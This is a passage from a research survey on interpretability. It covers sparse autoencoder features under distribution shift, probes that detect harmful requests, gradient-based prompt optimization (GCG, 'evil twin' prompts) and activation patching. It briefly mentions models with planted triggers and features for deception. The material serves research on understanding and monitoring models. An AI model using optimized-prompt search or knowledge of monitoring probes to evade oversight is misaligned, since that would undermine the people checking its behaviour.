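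The repair can also change what a feature means. For one prompt on which GPT-2 Small predicted "American", Lim and colleagues calculated whether three features favoured words for nationalities over unrelated words. With the original dictionary, their combined score was −0.55, so the features seemed to push the model away from nationality words. After the repair it was +1.39, although the features' activations were identical. The second result makes more sense for this prompt, but a researcher who had named the features using the original dictionary would have to recheck those names. Lim and colleagues warn that preserving features' activations does not guarantee that the features' meanings or effects stay the same.

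Before repairing a dictionary, a researcher has to notice that it no longer fits. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use the autoencoder itself to detect this. For an activation x with reconstruction x̂, their score is

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median squared error on the training text, zᵢ is the strength of feature i and pᵢ is how often that feature was active in training. The score is high when the reconstruction is poor or when rare features are strongly active.

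Suresh and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model trained only on simple stories without typing errors. When they put one typo in every word, nearly 30% more features became active on average. They conclude that the model infers spurious concepts from unfamiliar input. The feature count alone cannot establish this, because the dictionary might just need more features to describe an activation it doesn't fit. Either way, a high score is a reason not to rely on the features' usual names.

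### New combinations of known concepts

A dictionary can also fail on text that combines familiar concepts in a new way. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied this with synthetic activations, for which they knew the true concepts and directions. Their simplest example has three concepts, two of which are active at a time. The training data contains concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. This would be like training an autoencoder on French recipes and English food regulations, then testing it on a French regulation unrelated to food.

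In the training data, concept 1 never appears without concept 2, so training does little to make an autoencoder separate them. A classifier meant to detect concept 1 can do well by relying partly on concept 2, but it then fails when concept 1 appears with concept 3. In the three-concept example, sparse autoencoders did not reconstruct the held-out combination correctly.

The researchers then tested whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault. An encoder computes the features in one pass, using rules learned from the training data. They replaced it with an algorithm that runs a new search on each activation to find a small set of features that explains it. With the true dictionary, a classifier using this algorithm's output was right about 97% of the time on held-out combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With the autoencoder's own dictionary, the algorithm did little better than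 the encoder. The directions in the learned dictionary were wrong, and more training data did not fix them.

An older method that learns the dictionary through repeated searches did better with up to 500 concepts. It was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a simple classifier that used the activations directly. But with thousands of concepts, it also learned a poor dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning good dictionaries at scale is the main unsolved problem.

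So far, the evidence for this failure comes only from synthetic data. The study also applied the older method to two language models. On Gemma-2-2B, the method averaged 95.8% across eight datasets, compared with 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. But the test text followed the same distribution as the training text, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in ordinary language. It is still unknown how often language models encounter combinations that their dictionaries fail on.

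### Sparse features and plain probes under distribution shift

A more practical test is to use features to detect something in real text, then test the detector on different text. It is usually compared with a *probe*, a small classifier trained directly on a network's activations, which developers can also use to monitor a model. If sparse features correspond to the network's real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should not rely on accidental patterns in the training data and should work better on new text.

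In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. They collected 113 classification tasks and changed the test data for eight of them, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Plain probes usually performed better on the changed data than classifiers built on sparse features.

One task was to recognize whether a text contained the phrase "living room". The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it was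 inactive on the French one. The label was accurate for English but did not include this limit. The repair that Lim and colleagues propose would not help here, because it leaves the encoder unchanged, so the feature would stay inactive.

Kantamneni and colleagues also considered whether the classifiers had used irrelevant features. Keeping only the feature that another language model ranked as most relevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than the shift had lowered it. They concluded that the main problem was that the features themselves did not generalize to the shifted data.

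In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting requests with harmful intent. They trained classifiers on some datasets and tested them on others with new prompt wordings. A plain probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Classifiers using about 20 sparse autoencoder features fitted the familiar data well but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat text closed only about half of the gap. This supports the finding by Kissane and colleagues that the choice of training text matters, but better text may not be enough.

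Their most informative comparison was between a probe trained on the original activations and one trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions. Using the reconstructions lowered the AUROC by 0.0018 on familiar test data and by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on the new data. The reconstruction therefore discards information that hardly matters until the text changes. This would be expected if new text rotated the active subspace, but a missing feature could have the same effect.

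The comparison is not quite fair to sparse autoencoders, because the team also used them to clean the plain probe's training data. An early version of the harmless data contained questions, while the harmful data contained only instructions. The team noticed this because a sparse autoencoder feature for question marks separated the two so well, and they removed such differences before training either kind of classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal similar problems. The DeepMind team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but kept them as a tool for exploring data.

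Other results are mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that features for whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to new domains. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changed the training procedure and improved performance under distribution shift by 1.48% for Pythia and 2.4% for Gemma. In medical search, *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) found that a system trained on sparse features lost less accuracy on unfamiliar datasets than one trained on ordinary activations. But a version without sparsity often did about as well, so the advantage may have come from limiting the system's capacity.

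The kind of unfamiliar input matters too. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns against equating a test of whether a feature stays inactive on artificial inputs far from the training data with a test of whether it responds correctly to natural classes held out from training. A feature that is active on almost nothing would pass the first test and fail the second. The "living room" feature would do well on a test with random strings of characters, but we could not infer from that how it responds to French.

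### Features that transferred from text to images

The most striking evidence of successful transfer comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that accepts both text and images. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported training autoencoders only on the model's activations on text. When they gave the model images, a feature that was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of it. Features for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure also responded to relevant images. Unlike the "living room" feature, many features responded to the same concept in several languages.

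The explanations of these features still held when the inputs changed from text to images, which seems a much larger change than moving from web pages to financial filings. Claude 3 Sonnet had probably learned to represent a bridge in a picture and a bridge in a sentence along a shared direction, so a dictionary that found the direction in text could also use it for images. Whether an explanation transfers depends on whether the network represents the two inputs in the same way, so how different they look to a person may be a poor guide.

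It is harder to say how common this is, because Templeton and colleagues chose the four features for their straightforward interpretations and state that they are not a representative sample. The contrast with the "living room" feature could be due to the larger model, the much larger dictionary or the choice of examples, and no study has separated these explanations. A useful experiment would pick features at random, fix their labels using text alone, and measure how well the labels predict responses to images and other languages.

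Templeton and colleagues also acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to test whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. They are especially cautious about features for deception and power-seeking. Such a feature may be active because the text is about lies, not because the model is lying.

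## Optimized prompts and natural prompts in language models

Activation maximization can find inputs that no collection of natural data contains, but it is hard to apply to text because it works by changing the input a little at a time.

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but a token such as "cat" can only be replaced by a different token. Trying every prompt is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

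### Searching over tokens

One way around the problem is to search over embeddings instead of tokens. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, which a search can adjust smoothly. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) did this for 924 BERT neurons in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. The optimized vectors raised the neurons' activations to 42.5 on average, about 33 times the 1.28 reached with the most activating real word.

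However, the vectors did not resemble words. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, their similarity to the nearest word averaged 0.12. For comparison, "sofa" scores 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". Replacing each vector with its nearest word doesn't help, because for 99.7% of the neurons a different word excited the neuron more.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words are unfaithful explanations of single neurons, since words produce only about 3% of a neuron's potential activation. This doesn't follow if the explanation is meant to cover how BERT processes text, because no text produces the optimized vectors. They acknowledge that these vectors may be adversarial inputs. The method worked better when they optimized one vector for 250 neurons that a particular word activates strongly. The word nearest to the vector was then the expected one in 67% of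 cases.

Most later work searches over tokens and uses the gradient only to decide which replacements to try. The standard method is *greedy coordinate gradient*, or GCG. It represents each token as a list with one entry for every item in the vocabulary, which is 1 for the token in use and 0 for all others. The model can then calculate a gradient for every entry, including those for tokens that are not in the prompt. If g_v and g_w are the gradients for tokens v and w at some position, replacing v with w should change the activation by roughly g_w − g_v. The search repeats four steps:

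1. Calculate the gradient for every token at every position.
2. Shortlist the few hundred most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make a batch of new prompts, each with one token replaced by a random choice from a shortlist.
4. Run the model on all of them and keep the best.

The fourth step is necessary because a gradient describes very small changes, while replacing a token is a large one. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) checked the estimate on 50 sparse autoencoder features. Within the shortlist, replacements that the gradient ranked low improved the activation almost as often as those it ranked high, although the biggest improvements were mostly near the top of the ranking. The search also depends heavily on chance. Across several runs from the same prompt, the final activations for a typical feature differed by 20% of its highest activation in the dataset.

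Researchers can use the same search to look for a prompt that produces a chosen output. The pair below comes from a test in which a model must name the continent where a place X is located.

| Kind of prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Natural | X belongs to the continent of |
| Optimized | X Antarctica = sequelsStationrough |

The optimized prompt did better than reasonable human-written ones. It contains "Antarctica", one of the possible answers, so some of its success may come from making that answer more likely for every place.

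Optimized prompts usually look like this, and Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, offer a statistical explanation. The usual search looks for a prompt q that makes an answer a probable, without considering how probable q is as text. Many more strings are gibberish than are readable, so the search tends to find gibberish. They propose minimizing

−log P(a|q) − log P(q),

where the second term penalizes prompts that a language model finds improbable.

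Their own results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Adding the second term to GCG still produced gibberish when the search began from random tokens, but the prompts were much more fluent when it began from a readable question that a model trained to write backwards had generated from the answer. Nando Tezoh and colleagues got the most readable prompts by starting from such a question and sampling variations of it, though these prompts were slightly less effective than the original questions at producing the answer. Gibberish prompts therefore reflect how the search works and are not evidence that models prefer gibberish. It is still unclear how a model gets from such a prompt to a sensible answer.

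### The claim of separate pathways

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) was among the first studies to look inside language models to compare how they process human-written and optimized prompts. It used two OPT models with about 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, both very small by today's standards. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent an island belongs to, across 21 kinds of fact for the smaller model and 24 for the larger. The optimized prompts were of two kinds, one made of five tokens and the other of five vectors that need not correspond to any token.

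| Prompt | Accuracy, smaller model | Accuracy, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 29.5% | 28.8% |
| Optimized tokens | 43.4% | 46.1% |
| Optimized vectors | 54.9% | 58.0% |

The search used 1,000 examples of each kind of fact, while the people who wrote the natural prompts had not tuned them to these models. These scores therefore do not show that the models understand gibberish better than English.

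Kervadec and colleagues then compared which units the prompts activated. They counted a unit as active for a prompt if its activation was positive for more than 20% of the subjects, such as places or people, inserted into the prompt. They measured the overlap between two prompts as the number of units active for both, as a percentage of the number active for at least one. The average overlap was between 33% and 66% for prompts of the same type, and between 13% and 26% for prompts of different types.

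Two further results supported the same conclusion. A simple classifier could distinguish the types of prompt from the activations in any layer, even for kinds of fact it had not seen in training. The researchers also looked for units that were typical of one type of prompt and influenced the output, and listed the vocabulary items that activated them most. For human prompts, these were mostly ordinary English words. For optimized vectors they were punctuation, code and unusual characters, and for optimized tokens something in between.

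Kervadec and colleagues concluded from this that the models had by chance developed a distinct pathway for unnatural language. They suggested that this pathway was more than a collection of accidents, because some of the same units were active across many kinds of fact. Training was also necessary, since optimized tokens almost always scored 0% in models with random weights.

The overlap figures are weaker evidence for a separate pathway than they first appear. If two prompts activate equally many units, an overlap of 13 to 26 means that they share 23% to 41% of them, compared with 50% to 80% for an overlap of 33 to 66. Prompts of different types therefore still had many active units in common. The human prompts for each kind of fact were also close paraphrases. Among human prompts for the smaller model, the similarity of two prompts correlated with their overlap at 0.73, so the high overlap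 within this type may partly reflect shared words. A better comparison would include natural prompts that ask for the same fact in very different words or in another language.

The analysis of typical units also rests on few examples, only four units for optimized tokens in each model. Most importantly, the researchers did not disable any units to see whether the answers depended on them. They acknowledged that they could not explain how units that respond to punctuation help retrieve a fact.

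### A distinguishable state or a separate mechanism

Melamed, McCabe and Huang made such an intervention in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025). They tested 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights, and a small model trained on children's stories. Instead of making prompts for a single correct answer, they used the method of *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), which looks for an unreadable prompt that makes the model behave as it does after a given natural prompt p\*. The model writes n continuations d₁, …, dₙ of p\*, and the search looks for a prompt p that makes

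(1/n) · Σ [log P(dᵢ|p\*) − log P(dᵢ|p)]

as small as possible. The score is an estimate of the *KL divergence* between the model's behaviour after the two prompts, and it is zero if they make the continuations equally probable. Melamed and colleagues kept pairs with scores up to 10. With natural logarithms, a score of 10 means that a typical continuation is about 22,000 times less probable after the optimized prompt. Spread over many tokens this may be a modest difference, but some of the pairs were only loosely equivalent.

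The researchers first trained classifiers to tell optimized prompts from natural ones using the activations at the last token. These classifiers were highly accurate even when limited to a few activations. Two types of baseline classifier, one trained to separate natural prompts from other natural prompts and the other to separate natural prompts from random ones, did little better than chance.

The result for natural prompts is expected, but the result for random prompts is strange. If the random prompts were strings of random tokens, they should have been easy to distinguish from English, partly because their last tokens would be different. Melamed and colleagues do not explain the result. Taken at face value, it would mean that the classifiers detect something specific to optimized prompts rather than unfamiliar text in general. But there may also be a problem with the baseline, so it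 is safer to conclude only that optimized prompts leave the models in a recognizable state.

The researchers then set the most distinctive activations to zero, one layer at a time, and measured how much this changed the model's ten most likely next tokens. Removing these activations changed the predictions more than removing random ones did. In most layers, the effect was about the same for optimized and natural prompts, although the researchers had expected optimized prompts to be more sensitive. The exceptions were the first and last layers of some models.

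This is evidence against a pathway that only optimized prompts depend on, but it does not rule one out. The method selected activations by the difference between their averages for the two kinds of prompt. If some of those activations were higher for natural prompts and others were higher for optimized ones, removing them all could harm both kinds equally even if the pathways were separate. A stricter test would remove the two groups one at a time. If the pathways are separate, removing the first group should harm mainly natural prompts, and removing the second should harm mainly optimized ones.

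Another test would be to find activations that carry the answer when the model reads a natural prompt about France, then copy them into its processing of an optimized prompt about Japan. If the answer changed from Asia to Europe, the model would probably be using the same signal for both prompts from that point on. But interventions like these can put a model into states that no input produces, which makes their results harder to interpret.

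Even different signals don't necessarily mean separate mechanisms. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced how models complete sentences in which one person gives something to another, in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The traces grouped first by sentence structure and then by language. So models can use the same components with different signals for two ordinary prompts. To support the claim of a separate pathway, optimized prompts would have to differ from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

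Melamed and colleagues also translated each layer's activations into predictions of the next token. In the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, the predictions for a pair of prompts were similar in early layers, less similar in the middle layers and more similar again in the last few. As in image networks, the search guarantees some of the similarity in the last layers.

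The prompts themselves provide some evidence of shared processing. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), whose team included all three researchers from the 2023 study, analysed 208 optimized prompts of ten tokens for Pythia-6.9B, an open language model. In one pair, the natural prompt introduced a film critic's verdict and ended with an opening quotation mark. The optimized prompt was mostly nonsense but contained the word "critics" and also ended with a quotation mark. Both made the model generate the same sentence about a messy film that was worth seeing.

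Deleting or replacing the last token almost always changed the output. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the optimized prompts never occurred in the model's training data, but the last prompt token and the first output token formed a pair about as common as those in ordinary text. About 20% of the tokens could be deleted without affecting the output. Others acted as keywords that only a few related words could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

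Some of these manipulations had similar effects on natural prompts, so Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that optimized prompts exploit the way models process language in general. Their study did not compare activations, so it does not directly contradict the earlier one, but it reduces the need to explain the results by a special pathway. *Prompts have evil twins* also found that its prompts transferred between various models, which suggests that they do not depend only on one network's peculiarities.

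### Feature visualization for text

An optimized prompt can also serve as the textual equivalent of a feature visualization. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (2024), Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar adapted GCG for this purpose. For a prompt t with n tokens, their method maximizes

f(t) − λ · H(t),

where f(t) is the unit's activation and H(t) is the *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p over the prompt's tokens, with p being the probability that a language model gives each token after those before it. Gibberish has a high cross-entropy, so λ has the same role as the strength of a regularizer in images.

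The best value of λ varies from unit to unit, so the method keeps eight prompts and improves each with a different λ. This produces prompts ranging from fairly fluent ones that excite the unit moderately to unreadable ones that excite it strongly. The table shows some results for a neuron in the second layer of Pythia-12B. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the cross-entropy, and ordinary text of the same length has a perplexity of about 40.

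| Perplexity | Activation |
|---|---|
| 79 | 2.54 |
| 263 | 3.93 |
| 2,057 | 5.89 |
| 156,520 | 6.71 |

Most of the gain comes before the prompt becomes complete nonsense, and the last large loss of fluency buys little extra activation.

The most detailed case is a neuron in layer 10 that responds to phrases for giving examples, such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". In 60 runs, the search also found misspellings such as "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie example, if". Thompson and colleagues compared the results with the neuron's top 64 dataset examples from 500 million tokens of text. Optimized prompts with a cross-entropy close to that of ordinary text produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the dataset examples did.

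These triggers added to the explanation of the neuron without overturning it. The combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, which is hard to see in ordinary text because people seldom write "i.e." and "for example" together. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that dataset examples could have provided many of the other insights. The explanation holds only for activations above 5, because many unrelated prompts produce weaker ones. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs, so a single run could have missed the pattern. For another neuron, in layer 3, the search produced a higher activation than the strongest dataset example did, but the researchers still could not say what the neuron responds to.

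A broader comparison suggests that much of the method's advantage comes from unnatural text. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and searched for text that moved the activations as far as possible along each one. When the search could use any prompt, it beat a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text. The scan did slightly better when they kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, which they considered close enough to ordinary text.

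### Whether optimized text changes the explanation

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test with 715 tasks. In 205, a method has to write text that strongly activates a given sparse autoencoder feature. In another 500, it has to rewrite a sentence in a story so that the model predicts a different word later. The last ten involve models with planted triggers, which proved much harder to recover.

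Researchers tested the method of Thompson and colleagues and two variants of it. One variant regularly asks GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, to suggest new versions of the best prompts. The other keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and has a second model rewrite the text around them. The comparison included only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. All three methods activated the features more strongly than the top dataset examples at least about 95% of the time, and more strongly than text written by GPT-4o at least 97% of the time. The variant that rewrites the surrounding text beat the original method on 60% of features.

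The upper limit of 9 on cross-entropy is generous, because it allows a perplexity of about 8,100. Human raters generally found text with lower cross-entropy more fluent, but many of the winning prompts may still be unlike anything a person would write.

For two features, the optimized text pointed to a different explanation. The dataset examples for one suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but in the search, famous people from the past activated it more strongly. This broadened the explanation to include triggers that the top examples had missed. The other feature had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes dataset examples and automatic descriptions of features. The search showed that it responds mostly to the number 1. This corrects the description but does not show that the dataset examples lacked the right pattern. Graham and colleagues present both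 cases as illustrations and don't report how often such corrections occur.

In the story tasks, the search can succeed without revealing anything useful. In one story, the aim was to make the model describe a healthcare plan as "rash", meaning hasty. The search added "shingles", which made the medical meaning of "rash" more likely. In eight of a sample of 20 stories, the original method inserted the target word itself into the sentence. GPT-4o, which was given the target word, outperformed the original method in 87.5% of stories. Access to the model's internals is therefore most useful when the goal is not already clear from the text.

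Cardoso and colleagues questioned whether fluency is worth pursuing. Their method, ADAPT, first builds several groups of prompts from tokens that the model considers likely. It then alternates between replacements suggested by the gradient and by the model's own predictions, keeping the groups separate so that an early success in one doesn't displace the others. On 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, ADAPT reached higher activations than GCG for 70.4% of features and higher activations than Thompson and colleagues' method for 78.6%.

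In the same test, GCG beat the method of Thompson and colleagues on 63.2% of features, but in ContextBench it lost to that method on 92.4%. This is probably mainly because ContextBench excluded high-cross-entropy text, which ruled out most of GCG's prompts, while Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency. They also gave GCG six independent attempts at each feature. The ranking of these methods therefore depends on how natural the text has to be.

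They also asked three people, one of them an author, to rate prompts for 60 features from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples). GCG prompts with higher activations tended to get better ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations and did not significantly improve the ratings, while ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than those from either version of GCG. A prompt evidently doesn't have to be readable to be informative, since unrelated fragments can make a pattern obvious by repeating it.

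However, the raters saw an explanation of each feature and its dataset examples next to the prompts, so their ratings measure how well a prompt agrees with an existing explanation. A prompt that revealed a new trigger could score at most 4, and might well score 1 if the raters didn't recognize it.

Optimized text can reveal triggers that dataset examples miss, but only a few cases are documented, and in most of them the new triggers extended the original explanation instead of replacing it. To measure how often such triggers matter, researchers could adapt the test suggested earlier for images. They would explain each feature once from dataset examples and once from optimized text, then compare how well the two explanations predict activations on both ordinary and unusual text.

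## Causal tests that create unnatural inputs or internal states

To find out whether a network uses a unit to produce its answers, even when an explanation predicts the unit's activations perfectly, a researcher has to change the input or the activations and see whether the output changes. But the change may create an input or internal state that never occurs with natural data. The output then shows how the network responds to unfamiliar conditions, which may differ from how it normally works.

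### Deleting parts of an input

An early causal test deletes part of an input. Many methods score each pixel or word by how much it contributed to a network's decision. Researchers used to check these scores by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the network's accuracy fell.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much of the fall in accuracy can come from damaging the image itself. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour.

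| Training photographs | Test photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 76.68% |
| Intact | Damaged | 0.5% |
| Damaged | Damaged | 63.53% |

The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to recognize the objects. The original network failed on them mainly because they were off-distribution.

To fix this, they also deleted the supposedly important pixels from the training photographs, then trained a new network from scratch. They first tested this on artificial data with 16 numbers per example, only four of them informative, using a ranking that wrongly rated the uninformative numbers as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted numbers in that order, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the network after each deletion, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 uninformative numbers (75%) were gone. On photographs,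 the basic scoring methods they tested did no better than random rankings.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network being tested is not the one that the scores describe. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that blurring the maps of importance scores improved the maps' test results in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the network. The test seems to favour maps that lead to whole regions being deleted. On photographs of birds, deleting half the pixels at random left the retrained network with 71% accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%.

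Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain what goes wrong without retraining. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. The training data for this task didn't include that token, so every importance score depends on an output that is largely determined by arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights.

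They proposed adding damaged texts to the original training, so that the same network can both perform the task and be tested. This lowered the networks' accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised their accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points. After this training, deleting the words that an explanation picked out lowered the network's confidence by up to 24 points less than before. Some of the apparent success of explanations for ordinary networks had therefore come from the damage. Only someone who can train the network can use this remedy, which rules it out for most studies of existing language models.

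### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

*Activation patching* changes the activations inside a network instead of deleting parts of the input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with two sentences about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations. It should predict "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It should now predict "Rome".
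3. Run it on the Colosseum sentence again, but replace the activation of one component with the one stored in step 1.

If the third run moves the prediction towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats the third run for every component and compares the effects.

To measure the effect, let D be the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". The patching effect is

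(D_patched − D_Colosseum) / (D_Eiffel − D_Colosseum),

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the first answer. If D is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −4 for the Colosseum and −2 after the patch, the effect is 2/8, or 0.25.

### Corrupting with noise or with another word

The second run can use an artificial input instead of a natural sentence. In an influential 2022 version, Meng and colleagues kept the Eiffel Tower sentence but added strong Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name. This noise serves only to destroy information, unlike the noise used to map receptive fields. They then restored one component's activation to test whether that component could bring the answer back.

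Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping in another landmark, using 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small. They patched its MLP layers, which process each token separately. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, consistent with Meng and colleagues' conclusion that the model recalls facts in its early-middle layers. With a swapped landmark, the peak was barely visible, and the peak with noise was two to five times as high, depending on the settings. Even with noise, the peak was weak when they patched one layer at a time instead of several neighbouring layers together.

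The two methods also gave different results on a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier researchers had traced the answer, "Mary", to a group of *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in the text. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary". Each method identified heads that the other did not, though all of them were in the known group.

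Noise also made one head appear to hurt performance, although earlier evidence suggested that it helps. This head normally detects repeated names, but this behaviour largely disappeared when the repeated name was noisy. Noise also disrupted the heads that copy the answer. On ordinary sentences, these heads gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. With a swapped name, they behaved the same way with the two names' roles reversed, but noise split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct them fully recovered the original answer after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

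Zhang and Nanda conclude that noise probably puts the model into an off-distribution state, and they recommend swapping words where possible. They call the evidence tentative and don't dismiss earlier results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping words gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) later also favoured swapping words over adding noise. They add that results with noise depend heavily on the noise level, as receptive-field maps can. But a swap reveals only components that treat the two words differently. Replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden would miss a component that detects political leaders, because it responds to both. Results also depend on which words are changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first two names in the sentence instead of the repeated one, almost every variant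 of the method found all three main answer-copying heads, most of which it had previously missed.

### Internal states that no input produces

The patched run can have an unnatural internal state even when both sentences are natural. One component has its activation from the Eiffel Tower sentence while the others process the Colosseum sentence, and possibly no single sentence would produce that combination.

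Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show why unnatural internal states are hard to avoid. Suppose that the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Patching the second neuron's activation from the state (0, 1) into the state (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that patching single neurons will eventually produce a state outside the natural range unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found that three common methods, including sparse autoencoder reconstruction, produce states in language models that depart from the natural distribution.

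Such a departure is harmless if later layers ignore it. If the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 changes nothing. The danger is that an unnatural state may activate a pathway that natural inputs leave unused. Grant and colleagues construct an example in which the network computes the score

s = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5) + ReLU(h₂ − 0.5) + ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

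and assigns an input to class A if s is positive. Natural inputs produce only four states. The two for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the two for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third term is zero for all of them.

A common intervention adds the average difference between the classes, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B state. Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 0.5, so it counts as class A. The whole score comes from the third term, which plays no part in recognizing any natural input, although the intervention appears to have found what the network uses to distinguish the classes. The intervention also succeeds on the other class B state, but through the first term, which the network does use for class A. The class changes in the same way in both cases, so the output alone doesn't show which pathway produced the change.

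An unnatural state may also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the network normally gives a third answer, C, only when a separate context value exceeds 1, but after the intervention it gives C whenever that value exceeds 0.75. Someone who tested the intervention only at values of 0.75 or below would think it safe.

To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues trained interventions to produce states close to averages of suitable natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, this brought the states closer to the natural distribution without reducing the interventions' success. They caution that states close to the natural distribution can still activate hidden pathways, and they had no general method for recognizing harmful cases.

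### How common are misleading pathways?

The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for an intervention with a large effect. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns a direction in a layer's activations so that patching only along that direction changes the output as intended. It resembles activation maximization, but searches over directions instead of inputs.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network that copies a number x to show how such a search can mislead. Its three hidden units have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit holds x but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it weren't always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

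Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the output for x = 5, although the patch left the third unit unchanged. The second unit became active because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch carried part of that difference into the second.

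They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means the preference disappeared, and a negative number means it grew. The *residual stream* is the running total to which every component adds its output.

| Patch | One MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
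| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction, minus the part that the relevant later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, patching one direction had a large effect, although patching the whole layer did not. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The search found such directions even after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. Makelov and colleagues argue that similar directions probably exist in most MLP layers that lie between two components exchanging information through the residual stream. The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests, so they recommend searching there and checking the result in other ways.

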